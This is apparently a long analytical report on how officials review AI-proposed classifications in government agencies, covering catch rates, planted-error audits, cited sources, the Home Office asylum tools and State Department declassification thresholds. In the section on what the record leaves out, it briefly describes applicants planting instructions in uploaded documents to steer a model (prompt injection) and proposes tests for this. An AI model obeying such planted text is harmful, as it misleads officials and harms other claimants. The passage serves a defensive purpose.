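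This design could have separated d from w unusually well. Participants who chose before seeing the suggestions would give two answers for each case, so the researchers could count how often suggestions led people to correct mistakes and how often they led people to abandon right answers. The misleading labels would show how many people followed the program against the evidence in front of them. Kaplan made no firm predictions. People might accept suggestions to finish quickly, or distrust a program even when it was more accurate than they were.

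The plan also had weaknesses. The correct title would always be among the three suggestions, so the experiment could not test what happens when it is missing. Participants would always see cases with job duties before cases without them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of missing information from the effects of practice or boredom. Choosing among ten familiar jobs is also much easier than searching thousands of codes. Kaplan expected ordinary people to share the basic biases of trained coders, but she described the experiment as a first step before tests with BLS's own staff.

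The experiment's results do not appear to be public. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) catalogue of research papers seems to contain no report on it, though the findings may have been published elsewhere or kept internal. Records of the changes BLS coders made when reviewing the software's first codes, compared with independent experts' codes, would be better evidence about d and w than any online panel.

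### Why people and models miss the same cases

Review works best when the official finds the model's difficult cases easy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury-coding software could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, because its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Staff hoped that people could get those cases right, and wrote on a slide, "Maybe a human knows?"

He and Schonlau (2021), in *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, tested whether people and models make similar mistakes. They used three sets of survey answers, each coded independently by two people. In one survey, respondents said what a patient should do if his doctor wants to see him in two weeks but the receptionist has no appointment for over a month. Coders classed each answer as proactive, somewhat proactive, passive or counterproductive. The other two surveys asked people what they had considered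 when rating their happiness or their satisfaction with democracy in Germany.

The researchers trained two conventional models on part of each set and tested them on the rest. Both models classified answers by the words and pairs of words they contained. For example, they tended to class any answer containing "2 weeks" as proactive, because most people who used the phrase wanted Joe to insist on being seen in time. The models also estimated how likely they were to be wrong about each answer. He and Schonlau used these estimates to sort the test answers into about 30 groups, from easy to hard, and calculated how often each person and each model erred in each group.

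The table shows how closely the error rates moved together across the groups. A correlation of 1 means they rose and fell together exactly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Survey | Person and model | Two people | Two models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient Joe | 0.44 to 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Happiness | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Democracy | 0.31 to 0.53 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

People and models tended to struggle with the same answers, with about as much overlap as between two people. Yet the models were right only 58 to 79 per cent of the time overall, compared with 82 to 97 per cent for the people.

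Officials can catch fewer of a model's mistakes when both find the same cases hard. Suppose a model and an official are each wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors were unrelated, the official would be wrong in 10 of the model's 100 error cases and could correct the other 90. Suppose instead that 800 of the cases are easy, with an error rate of 2 per cent for both, and 200 are hard, with an error rate of 42 per cent for both. Each is still wrong in 100 cases overall. But even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both are wrong in about 36 of the same cases, nearly all of them hard. The official could then correct at most 64 of the model's errors, even if the proposal had no influence on them.

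Seeing the model's proposal probably makes officials' decisions worse in hard cases, because they have less reason to reject its answer. An official who is unsure whether a product is a toy or a clock may well accept whichever category the model proposed.

The study shows that people and models had trouble with the same answers, but not that they chose the same wrong category. If they choose different wrong categories, the disagreement can at least alert someone. The study's method may also understate how often people share mistakes, because the researchers took the two coders' agreed answer as correct and resolved only the disagreements. If both coders made the same mistake, it would have counted as correct.

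Language models may behave differently from these older models, which could not follow the meaning of a sentence. He and Schonlau concluded that a second automated coder would be redundant, because their two models miscoded almost exactly the same answers. At Insee, a vote of three language models was more accurate than any one of them, so their errors must have differed somewhat. An official's errors may also differ from a language model's, but an agency would have to test whether they do on its own cases.

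Officials and the model make some of the same errors because the file lacks the fact needed to classify the case. Other shared errors come from habit. If a model has learned an office's habitual mistake, officials will see the category they usually choose on the screen and confirm it.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

Statistical offices learned long before language models that people check an answer poorly when they can see it as they check. In Lyberg and Dean's work, for example, verifiers often missed more than half of a colleague's errors.

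If officials check a model's work no better than the verifiers checked their colleagues', review will often achieve little. The US Census Bureau's language model is wrong in about 6 per cent of cases. A reviewer who wrongly changed 3 per cent of its correct answers (w) would have to correct 47 per cent of its errors just to remove as many errors as they added. The verifiers would often have corrected a smaller share than that, though people may treat a colleague's work differently from a model's.

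An agency can get an independent second opinion by hiding the proposal until the official has chosen a category. Software then compares the two answers and sends any disagreement to a specialist. In the example with easy and hard cases, the model and the official would both be wrong in about 36 cases. If the scheme has only two categories, they would disagree in about 128 others. A specialist who resolved all of those correctly would leave about 36 errors, or 3.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the model or the official alone.

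This is much better than the 8.7 per cent in the first example, where the official saw the proposal and corrected 40 per cent of the errors. But the official has to work out every category from scratch and the specialist then has to decide more than one case in eight, so an agency that bought the model to save staff time would not save any. It could justify the expense for fraud findings or other serious decisions, but hardly for millions of routine codes.

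A cheaper version would show the official the proposal after their first answer and let them change it, without involving a specialist. This would protect the official's initial judgement from the model's influence, but seeing the proposal could still make them doubt and abandon a right answer, a possibility raised in Kaplan's plan. The agency should record both answers. If officials change from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, it should stop showing them the proposal.

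Agencies can also reserve independent coding for the cases that most need it. *On the Automatic Coding of Text Answers to Open-ended Questions in Surveys*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, proposes training a model on answers that two people have coded, so that it can predict which answers a single coder is likely to get wrong. A second person then codes those answers. The thesis reports that this reduces coding errors. The second coder has no suggestion from the model to copy, because the model only selects which answers need a second coder.

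Giving people and AI separate parts of a task may also work better than having both do all of it. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the work was divided this way, including when compared with the better of the two alone. They caution that this is an association and may reflect other features of those experiments. Their 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to establish a benefit. In a benefits office, a model might extract a claimant's income and dates from the file while an official decides whether the claimant is fit for work, so neither checks the other's conclusion.

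### Planted errors and reasons

An agency can measure d by planting wrong proposals among the real ones and counting how many officials correct. This takes much less work than finding genuine mistakes. If a model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the agency would need an independent review of about 10,000 cases to find 200 errors. If it instead plants 200 errors and officials correct 80, it can estimate d at 40 per cent, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. It can estimate w similarly by including cases where experts have already confirmed the proposed category.

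The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. A customs officer who notices an obviously wrong category could still miss plastic filament classified under the heading for raw plastic. The best source is a collection of the model's past mistakes that experts have corrected. The software must also restore the right category before the decision takes effect, so that the test doesn't harm a claimant or an importer.

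An individual official who catches four of ten planted errors could easily have a true catch rate anywhere between 10 and 70 per cent, so the test is better suited to measuring a whole office or comparing two screen designs than to ranking staff. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the decline that Spatola describes is happening.

Planting errors might also make officials more attentive, because they would see mistakes more often and know that some were tests. If a model has a 2 per cent error rate, adding two wrong proposals to every hundred would roughly double the number of errors officials see. If this makes them more attentive, the measured d will be higher than it would be without the test, so the agency would have to keep planting errors to keep the benefit.

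Officials may also let mistakes through if rejecting a proposal takes more effort than accepting it. Suppose they can accept a proposal with one click but must write a reason to reject it. If they have 84 seconds per case and writing the reason takes two minutes, they have an incentive to accept doubtful proposals.

A requirement like this can reduce mistaken overrides as well as justified ones, so its effect on accuracy depends on the model. Suppose it halves d from 40 to 20 per cent and cuts w from 3 to 1 per cent. If the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the final error rate rises slightly, from 8.7 to 8.9 per cent. If the model is wrong in 2 per cent, the rate falls from 4.1 to 2.6 per cent, though issuing the model's categories without review would still be more accurate. The one-sided rule does most damage where the model is often wrong and officials are good at noticing it, which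 is also where their review is most valuable.

Requiring officials to give a reason whether they accept or reject a proposal removes this incentive. They would record the fact that decided the category, for example that a filament is more than 1 mm thick. This takes longer, and a busy official may just copy the model's explanation. To test the requirement, an agency could ask for reasons for acceptance in half of its offices, plant the same wrong proposals in all of them, and see whether officials who must give those reasons correct more of the errors.

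## Do retrieved sources make a proposal easier to check?

An official who has to give a reason for accepting a proposal needs to know which rule it is based on. A retrieval-augmented assistant can show that rule beside the category, because it fetches text from the classification scheme before it answers. This should help officials catch some mistakes quickly, such as a category whose definition excludes the case. It helps much less if the assistant did not fetch the rule that decides the case, because the official then sees a different rule that looks sound.

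Most advantages of showing sources have a matching weakness of this kind. How much an agency gains depends largely on what the collection contains and whether officials read the sources the assistant shows them.

### Reading the rule behind a proposal

An official who doubts a category but sees no source has to search from scratch. The UK Home Office had this problem when it tested an AI tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), some caseworkers said the tool saved them little time for this reason. A second tool, which searches guidance on conditions in claimants' home countries, does give references. Users said it provided enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, though this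 figure does not measure whether the references were correct.

A reference is useful only if it supports the category. Courts have had trouble with references that don't support the point being made, and Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools* counts around fifty reported cases involving fake citations in England and Wales. The UK's immigration tribunal now makes lawyers who apply for judicial review confirm that every authority they cite exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports their point.

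An assistant that can cite only documents in its own collection should easily pass the first two tests, and software can check both. The third test is harder. For example, the subheading that a customs system wrongly chose for 3D-printer filament exists and names the right material. To catch the error, an official would have to notice that the subheading covers only primary forms.

Software can do part of the third test when the answer contains a number. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes an assistant that tells people in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala how to complete official procedures. Whenever its language model writes an answer, a separate program checks that every fee in it appears in the official record the system retrieved. Auditors found no invented amounts in 40 such answers, although a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate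 of almost 9 per cent. The check also does not detect when the system has retrieved the record for the wrong procedure.

A model may also choose a category for some other reason and then cite whichever passage fits it best. It could recognise a common product from its training and make little use of the passages in its prompt. The official would see the same category and citation either way. An agency can test for this by changing the cited rule in a test copy of its collection and running the same cases again. If the model was relying on the rule, its answers should change.

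A citation may also reassure officials who never open it, because a reference to a numbered legal note can look like proof that someone has already checked the rule. Citations may be no better than the explanations Green discusses, which often do not help people notice mistakes.

### Changing a rule by replacing a document

A conventional classifier needs new examples when the rules change. When BLS adopted a new version of its injury classification, for example, the share of codes left to people more than doubled. A retrieval-augmented assistant can apply a new rule as soon as someone adds it to the document collection.

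Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, tested this on hate speech, because social media companies often change which groups their policies protect. The researchers worked for Contextual AI, the company that built the system. For each statement, the system fetched the relevant parts of a written policy, and a language model decided whether the statement broke it. They scored the results with a measure called F1:

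F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged statements that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful statements that the system flags. On 3,728 statements, most of them about seven commonly protected groups, the system scored 0.988. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.996 when the researchers counted only its hate categories.

The researchers then added three groups to the policy's list without retraining the model: Trump voters, homeless people, and furries, who identify with animal characters. On 1,380 new statements about these groups, the system scored 0.972. This is weak evidence that the new policy made the difference, because OpenAI's tool scored 0.968 in its default settings. A system that flags almost any insult would do well on this test regardless of the policy.

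Removing groups from the list was a better test. With all three groups listed, the system flagged 94 to 99 per cent of the attacks on each. When Willats and colleagues removed one group at a time, so that attacks on it no longer broke the policy, the system flagged at most 4 per cent of those attacks. Its answers therefore depended on the policy text, and an agency would want to establish this before trusting an assistant's citations.

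But removing one group also affected the others. The table shows the share of attacks on the still-protected groups that the system caught.

| Policy | Trump voters | Furries | Homeless people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three protected | 94.1% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Trump voters removed | – | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Furries removed | 86.4% | – | 98.6% |
| Homeless people removed | 85.0% | 98.0% | – |

When Willats and colleagues removed furries from the list, the system missed 48 of 354 attacks on Trump voters, up from 21. Removing homeless people from the list raised the number to 53. The researchers suspect that overlapping wording in the policy caused the increases. An agency that replaces one rule should therefore retest categories it did not mean to change.

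Adding a name to a list is also about the simplest change to a rule, whereas a tariff revision can move goods between headings and rewrite the exclusions that connect them. The test statements came from templates and are much tidier than a customs declaration or a benefit claim. The study shows that replacing a document can work without retraining, but an agency with more complicated rules would need its own evidence.

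The assistant will quote an old document in the same confident tone as a new one. If an office adds this year's guidance but forgets to delete last year's, the search could return either. In asylum work, the guidance on a country may predate the fall of its government. An official can spot outdated sources more easily if the screen shows the date of each one. Someone also has to be responsible for the collection, remove superseded documents and clear any stored answers that relied on them.

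### What the record leaves out

A retrieval-augmented assistant can save the passages it fetched, the version of each document and the candidates it considered. If a category turns out to be wrong, a reviewer can see whether the search missed the rule or the model misapplied it. Insee could trace its system's errors this way, as could Zhang and colleagues. Officials who decide from memory leave no comparable record unless they write one.

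But the record does not list what the assistant failed to find. ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an essay by two computer scientists, argues that omissions from a model's output can do much more harm than irrelevant material, which is easy to disregard. In one of its examples, a summary of someone's history leaves out that they support a relative with a severe chronic condition. A caseworker who relies on the summary may overestimate how much time and money the person has.

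Even adding correct documents to a collection can make the right one harder to find. Cruz Degante stored Tlaxcala's 1,143 official procedures together with 924 entries from its telephone directory. The search ranked the right procedure first for 119 of 130 test queries when the collection held only the procedures, but for 111 when it also included the directory entries. Short directory entries had pushed the right procedures out of first place, and a user would have had no obvious sign that anything was missing.

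ETHOS recommends organising the omitted material so that people can skim it for anything important. A classification assistant could similarly list the categories it rejected, with the reason for each. This would help officials notice a rule that the search found and the model set aside, but not one missing from the collection. When a rule is missing, the assistant has to recognise that it has no adequate source and stop. The Tlaxcala system can decline to answer or ask the user to clarify, but 53 per cent of people left after it showed them a menu of options. Officials are less likely to leave, though they may learn to click through a question that appears too often.

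The applicant's words can also influence what the assistant finds. An importer who knows the tariff could describe a product in the language of a heading with a lower duty, which would make a similarity search more likely to return that heading. An applicant could also put instructions to the model in an uploaded document (prompt injection). Language models process the rules and the applicant's text in the same prompt and may confuse the two. The official might then see a genuine citation for a category the applicant steered the model towards.

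An agency can test whether the wording of an application affects the model's choice of category by rewording test cases without changing the facts, and by planting instructions in some of them. If the category changes, the wording has too much influence. Keeping the applicant's text separate from the model's instructions may reduce this risk, but an official still has to check that the description matches the goods or the claim.

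### Marking passages for the analyst

An assistant can mark the relevant passages without proposing a category, and leave the decision to the official. One example is the FOIA Assistant, which Branting, Brown and colleagues built for US federal agencies and describe in *Decision support for detecting sensitive text in government records* (2023). It highlights text that may be exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, and an analyst accepts, rejects or ignores each suggestion. The tool classifies sentences in the record and does not look up the law, so it is not retrieval-augmented, but a retrieval-augmented assistant could present its evidence in the same way.

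The hardest exemption to detect covers deliberative material, meaning the advice, opinions and recommendations officials give before a decision, and exists so that they can speak candidly to each other. To train and test the tool, the researchers used files from the Clinton presidential library, found by searching for the names of two domestic policy advisers, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice. They labelled each sentence as deliberative or not, judging it on its own. The four batches they used contained 3,962 sentences, about a third of them deliberative.

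Labelling single sentences made the task easier for a model but left out part of the legal question. In one document, a factual description of an online maths quiz was exempt because it followed the words "The president could:". In another, a women's rights organisation gave its opinion in a letter to the White House, which was not exempt on this ground because it came from outside the government. A tool that reads one sentence at a time cannot tell these cases apart, so the analyst has to consider the whole document.

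Branting and colleagues compared three models, and the best overall was BERT, an early language model that they trained further for this task. They report its balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of deliberative sentences flagged + share of other sentences left unflagged) ÷ 2

BERT's median scores in the researchers' five experiments were between 0.72 and 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers left out a fifth batch of files, in which only 8 per cent of sentences were deliberative, so these scores may be a poor guide to BERT's performance on requests where exempt text is rare.

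The next table shows why this matters. It gives the results for 1,000 sentences if the tool handles 76 per cent of each kind correctly, which is within the reported range.

| Share that is deliberative | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 33% | 251 | 79 | 161 |
| 8% | 61 | 19 | 221 |

About three in five flags in the first row are right, but only about one in five in the second. An analyst who accepted every suggestion in the second row would withhold 221 sentences that the public is entitled to read. An analyst who looked only at the highlighted text would release 19 that are exempt.

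The researchers had good reason to leave the decision with analysts. They interviewed three experts from one agency, with 29 years of experience between them, and asked them to explain the redactions in a real record. In workshops, the experts ranked possible features, sorted examples of exempt text and helped design the screen. They wanted a tool that would make them more aware of sensitive material without seeming to automate their professional judgement.

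These sessions shaped the design but did not test whether the tool helps. Branting and colleagues cite a 2020 study by McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, in which a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.7 made reviewers of sensitive records faster and more accurate. Branting and colleagues left a similar test of the FOIA Assistant for future work, so their conclusion that such a system can improve speed, accuracy and consistency is plausible but unproven for their tool.

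The interface can also undo some of the benefit. Analysts can accept a suggestion by pressing the space bar, and a "Redact All" button accepts every suggestion in the current list. Bulk acceptance makes sense for a telephone number that appears 50 times, but opinions and recommendations depend on context, so accepting those in bulk would in practice make the tool the final classifier. An agency could prevent this by allowing bulk acceptance only for identical text.

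### The Home Office's asylum tools

The FOIA Assistant highlights the original text, whereas the Home Office's two asylum tools write new text, so they can reframe or omit relevant facts, as Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* points out. The group, which campaigns on digital rights and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, says they run on GPT-4o, a model well behind today's best. Caseworkers must still make every decision, but what they notice in a long transcript or policy document may depend on what the tool mentions.

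The Home Office piloted the tools between May and December 2024 and compared caseworkers who used them with colleagues who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Errors found | 9% of summaries inaccurate or incomplete | Only users' opinions reported |
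| Users' doubts | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |
| Decision quality | Similar with and without the tool | Similar with and without the tool |

The time savings are substantial, though caseworkers logged their own times and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative. It is less clear where the savings came from. Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the 23 minutes saved are time otherwise spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces that reading. A summary might also help caseworkers find their way around a transcript more quickly. The pilot did not record which parts caseworkers read, so it cannot show how the summaries saved time.

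The Home Office measured decision quality, but not well enough to rule out harm. It compared how many sampled decisions from each group passed its usual quality checks, but the evaluation does not give the sample size. More importantly, specialists had read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9 per cent they found inaccurate or incomplete, so the result applies to summaries that a specialist had already approved. The 23 minutes also count only the caseworkers' time.

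The quality checks were unreliable. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of decisions met the target standard in the year to October 2025 by the inspectors' calculation, and 62 per cent by the Home Office's. The inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers assessed the specialists who carry out the checks, and found only 38 per cent of the specialists' assessments of decisions satisfactory. The figure was lower in the previous 12 months, when the Home Office was testing the summaries. With checks this poor, a tool could make decisions somewhat better or worse without anyone noticing.

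The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum caseworkers by July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. Specialists no longer approve every summary first, but they checked 203 between April and July 2026, and 22 per cent failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed again.

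Open Rights Group compares the current failure rate of 22 per cent with the pilot's 9 per cent, but the two figures may measure different things. Illingworth quotes the Home Office as saying that a summary fails if reviewers find it not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. Reviewers also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on that does not make it fail. The pilot's 9 per cent included summaries with missing information. The current rate could therefore leave out summaries that omit important facts, and omissions are the errors a caseworker is least likely to see.

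The group also criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3 per cent of summaries. The percentage matters less than it seems, because a random sample of 203 summaries would estimate a failure rate of 22 per cent to within about six percentage points. But that sample would be far too small to compare failure rates across nationalities or types of claim, and checking it does not protect the claimants whose summaries nobody checked.

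Caseworkers do not seem to be filling that gap. Illingworth reports that the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven messages in four months. If anything close to 22 per cent of summaries were failing, caseworkers must have missed most of the faults or not reported them. Claimants might notice an omission straight away, but the Home Office does not show them the summary.

Ministers' main answer is that caseworkers do not rely on the tools alone. In *Asylum*, a minister's reply to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026) states that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Requiring caseworkers to read all the evidence is right, but a check on the finished decision may not show whether someone read a 50-page transcript or a summary of it.

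Norris also told Parliament in April 2026 that specialists were still testing the search tool. By August, his successor had confirmed that this testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Testing should have continued, because guidance on other countries keeps changing and a tool that worked last year may now return an outdated passage. The borders inspectorate has found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools "were varied", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

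### What an agency can measure

An agency can start by measuring how often the assistant retrieves every rule needed to decide a case. Experts would list those rules, including exclusions and definitions, for a sample of cases, and the agency would count the cases in which the assistant retrieved all of them. Checking only for the correct heading would overstate the assistant's performance, because it can find the heading without the note that explains why it applies. The agency should also delete the deciding rule from a test copy of the collection and run the case again. The assistant should then report that it lacks a source instead of citing the next best passage.

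The next measure is how often the citation supports the category. People who know the scheme can read the facts, the category and the cited passage, without the model's explanation, and judge whether the passage is enough. They should also check cases where the category is right, because officials who see correct answers with irrelevant citations learn to ignore citations. Repeating some cases with a changed rule, as in the hate speech study, shows whether the model's answers depend on the text it cites.

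Software can easily record how often officials open the source. Suppose a model misclassifies 100 cases. In 60 of them, the cited passage reveals the mistake. In the other 40, the passage seems to support the category because the deciding note is missing. If officials open 30 per cent of citations and notice every mistake the passages reveal, they catch 18 errors. If they open 80 per cent, they catch 48. Even if they opened every citation, they would still miss 40 errors, which only a better search or a more complete collection could reduce.

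At this error rate, officials who wrongly change 3 per cent of the correct proposals add 27 errors, so catching only 18 incorrect proposals would leave the results worse than before the officials checked them.

A click does not prove that someone read the passage, and an experienced official may know the rule without opening it. The agency should therefore combine these records with a test using planted errors. It could show citations to only half of its officials and give both groups the same deliberately wrong proposals. If the officials with citations correct more of the errors, the sources are helping. If they correct fewer and rarely open the sources, the citations are probably reassuring them even though they haven't read the sources.

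## How can cases be split between the model and the official?

Checking a model's proposal takes an official's time even when the proposal is right, and a poor check can make the result worse. An agency can avoid much of this by letting the model decide the cases it is likely to get right and sending the rest to officials. The agency then has to decide how confident the model must be for its category to take effect without a check.

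Suppose an error costs c, a review costs r, and an official who decides a case gets it wrong with probability e. If the model is right with probability p, issuing its category costs (1 − p)c on average. Sending the case to an official costs r + ec. Issuing is cheaper when (1 − p)c is less than r + ec, which means:

p > 1 − e − r ÷ c

With c = $200, r = $6 and e = 5 per cent, p must exceed 92 per cent. At exactly 92 per cent, either choice costs $16 on average. In the next table, r and e stay the same and the cost of an error changes.

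| Cost of an error | Threshold |
|---:|---:|
| $20 | 65% |
| $200 | 92% |
| $2,000 | 94.7% |
| $20,000 | 95.0% |

The threshold never rises above 95 per cent, because a model that is right more often than the official is the better choice even if review is free. When errors are very costly, an agency may gain more from improving its reviews than from reviewing more cases. For example, if two officials reviewing together cost $12 and err in 1 per cent of cases, the threshold for a $20,000 error rises to about 99 per cent.

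Agencies can easily underestimate r. When the US State Department surveyed users of its internal chatbot, StateChat, most regular users said it saved them time. But some of the others complained that checking its output took longer than doing the task by hand, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. The value of e must also reflect how officials actually work, including any influence the model's proposal has on them.

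### Two thresholds with a band between them

The formula assumes that all errors cost the same, which is rarely true of benefit claims. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claimant costs $800 and wrongly paying one costs $200. A review still costs $6, and officials err in 5 per cent of cases, whether or not the claimant is eligible. Let q be the probability that the claimant is eligible. The agency has three options.

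| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Issue "eligible" | 200(1 − q) |
| Issue "not eligible" | 800q |
| Send to an official | 6 + 0.05 × [800q + 200(1 − q)] = 16 + 30q |

Issuing "eligible" is cheapest when q is above 80 per cent, and issuing "not eligible" is cheapest when q is below about 2 per cent. Officials should decide the cases in between. If each type of error cost $200, the thresholds would be 92 and 8 per cent.

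The model now refuses a claim only if the claimant is at least about 98 per cent likely to be ineligible, but approves one if the claimant is at least 80 per cent likely to be eligible. The approval threshold fell from 92 per cent because officials also refuse some eligible claimants, and refusing an eligible claimant now costs more. The band of cases sent to officials disappears if reviews cost too much, which in this example means more than $144 each.

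A classifier that can decline to decide a case has a "reject option", an idea usually credited to C. K. Chow. Nobody can measure exactly how much harm a wrongful refusal does, but any agency that sets two thresholds implicitly gives that harm a weight, so it should choose the weight openly.

### Sending officials the cases they are good at

A fixed value of e is accurate only if officials are equally good at every kind of case. Suppose a model is 90 per cent likely to be right about each of two claims, one that depends on an income calculation and one that depends on whether the claimant is fit for work. Suppose also that officials get 20 per cent of the income calculations wrong but only 1 per cent of the fitness cases, because they can interview the claimant. With the earlier costs of $200 and $6, the threshold is 77 per cent for the income claim and 96 per cent for the fitness claim. The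 model should therefore decide the income claim and leave the fitness claim to an official. A single threshold of 92 per cent would send both to officials.

Learning to defer means training a system to make this comparison. The system estimates how likely the model and the official each are to be right about a case, and sends the case to whichever will probably do better after allowing for cost. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes research on "algorithmic triage", where a similar policy assigns some cases to a classifier and the rest to a human expert. To train such a system, an agency needs a record of what officials decided on their own in cases where it knows the right answer. Few agencies have one, and it would need updating as staff and models change.

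A language model can also route cases by following written instructions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to choose between an AI assistant and a human rater before either has answered. The AI is the default because it outperforms lay people on most questions. The model should choose the human only if the question fits one of a few narrow patterns where lay people with internet access clearly do better. An agency could write a similar prompt to divide cases between an AI assistant and its own staff, but it would first have to find out which cases its staff handle better.

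### Declassifying US diplomatic cables

The State Department uses two thresholds to decide which old diplomatic cables, the messages between Washington and its posts abroad, can be declassified. Under an executive order, classified records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to exempt them. Three officials involved in the project explain in FedScoop's *The Department of State's pilot project approach to AI adoption* that about six reviewers did this work. In most years they could not read all of the 112,000 to 133,000 cables due for review, so they prioritized those most likely to need protection.

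The State Department's data scientists trained a conventional classifier, not a language model, on reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. The classifier gives each cable a score between 0 and 1, with low scores for cables that resemble those reviewers released. According to *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), it marks cables scoring below 0.10 for release and those above 0.90 for continued classification, and reviewers decide the rest.

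The department first tested the model on more than 78,000 cables from 1997 that people had already reviewed. Its decisions matched the reviewers' about 96 per cent of the time, and it could reduce manual review by up to 63 per cent, according to Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing*. The three officials put the agreement rate at more than 97 per cent.

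State then used the model for the 121,536 cables from 1998. Reviewers checked some of its decisions, the data scientists retrained it on the results, and reviewers checked again.

| | First round | After retraining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model would release | 60% | 91% |
| Model unsure | 39% | 8% |
| Model would keep classified | 1% | 1% |
| Agreement on checked releases | 99.9% of 1,587 | 99.5% of 2,037 |
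| Agreement on checked exemptions | 86.9% of 1,427 | 58.1% of 405 |

Reviewers decided 20 per cent of the cables. They read the uncertain ones, a random sample of the releases, and every cable the model marked to stay classified, since these were rare enough for people to check them all. State accepted the model's decision to release the other 80 per cent, so the model was the final classifier for most cables, although Jeffery Charlston, who heads the review programme, writes in Perspectives on History (2023) that human experts exercise the final judgement.

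By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, and the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that it cut the volume for people to review by 80 per cent. The three officials writing in FedScoop had forecast that it would save almost $8 million in labour over ten years. But an 80 per cent reduction may not be enough for long. More than 650,000 cables from 2006 will need review, and the same reduction would leave about 130,000 for people, roughly as many as the six reviewers struggled to get through before they had the model.

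### What the agreement rate leaves out

An agreement rate of 96 per cent is weak evidence that a program can identify the cables that should stay classified, because reviewers release nearly everything. Only 2 per cent of the 1998 cables stayed classified. If the share was similar in 1997, a program that released every cable would have agreed with the reviewers about 98 per cent of the time.

Separate accuracy figures for release and exemption decisions are more useful. Charlston reports that in the 1997 test the model was correct in 99.29 per cent of its decisions to release and 81.43 per cent of its decisions to exempt. He says State deliberately made the model err towards exemption, since people would check the exemptions anyway.

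Even a very low error rate among releases can mean releasing a large share of the sensitive cables. In the second check of the 1998 cables, reviewers disagreed with 0.5 per cent of the releases. If that rate held for the roughly 97,000 cables on which State accepted the model's decision, reviewers would have kept about 490 of them classified. State exempted only about 2,400 cables in total, so the model would have released roughly one in six of the cables that needed protection. This rough estimate assumes the reviewers were right whenever they disagreed with the model.

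The reviewers were not always right. Agreement on exemptions fell to 58.1 per cent in the second check, well below the 85 per cent State expected. Stehle and colleagues attribute this to reviewers misinterpreting the guidance, and say that reinforcing the policy solved the problem. Eric Stein, a senior State official, also attributed some of the pilot's disagreements to faulty data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot*. That article mislabels the agreement rate as "accuracy".

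The Energy Department has measured errors more directly. In 2006 its reviewers re-examined more than 2.5 million pages of declassified records at the National Archives and found nine that should have stayed secret, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006). They were looking for nuclear weapons information, a narrower category than the material in diplomatic cables, so the two error rates are not comparable. But State could run a similar check by having specialists search a sample of released cables for sensitive information without knowing what the model or earlier reviewers decided.

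State's model should be compared with what the department did before. A sensitive cable that nobody had time to read could lose its protection automatically, so a model that misses one in six might still be an improvement. State has not had a human review of every cable to compare the model with. Independent scrutiny has also weakened. The department used to brief its Historical Advisory Committee, a group of independent historians, on its declassification methods, but the White House has since dismissed all the members, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

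### How many cases to check

An agency can limit its uncertainty about the cases a model issues by checking an audit sample. Suppose it checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, each case would have a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the chance of finding no errors would be:

0.99^300 = 4.9%

If an agency checks 300 cases and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. The limit rises with each error found.

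| Errors found | Upper limit, 300 checks | Upper limit, 3,000 checks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
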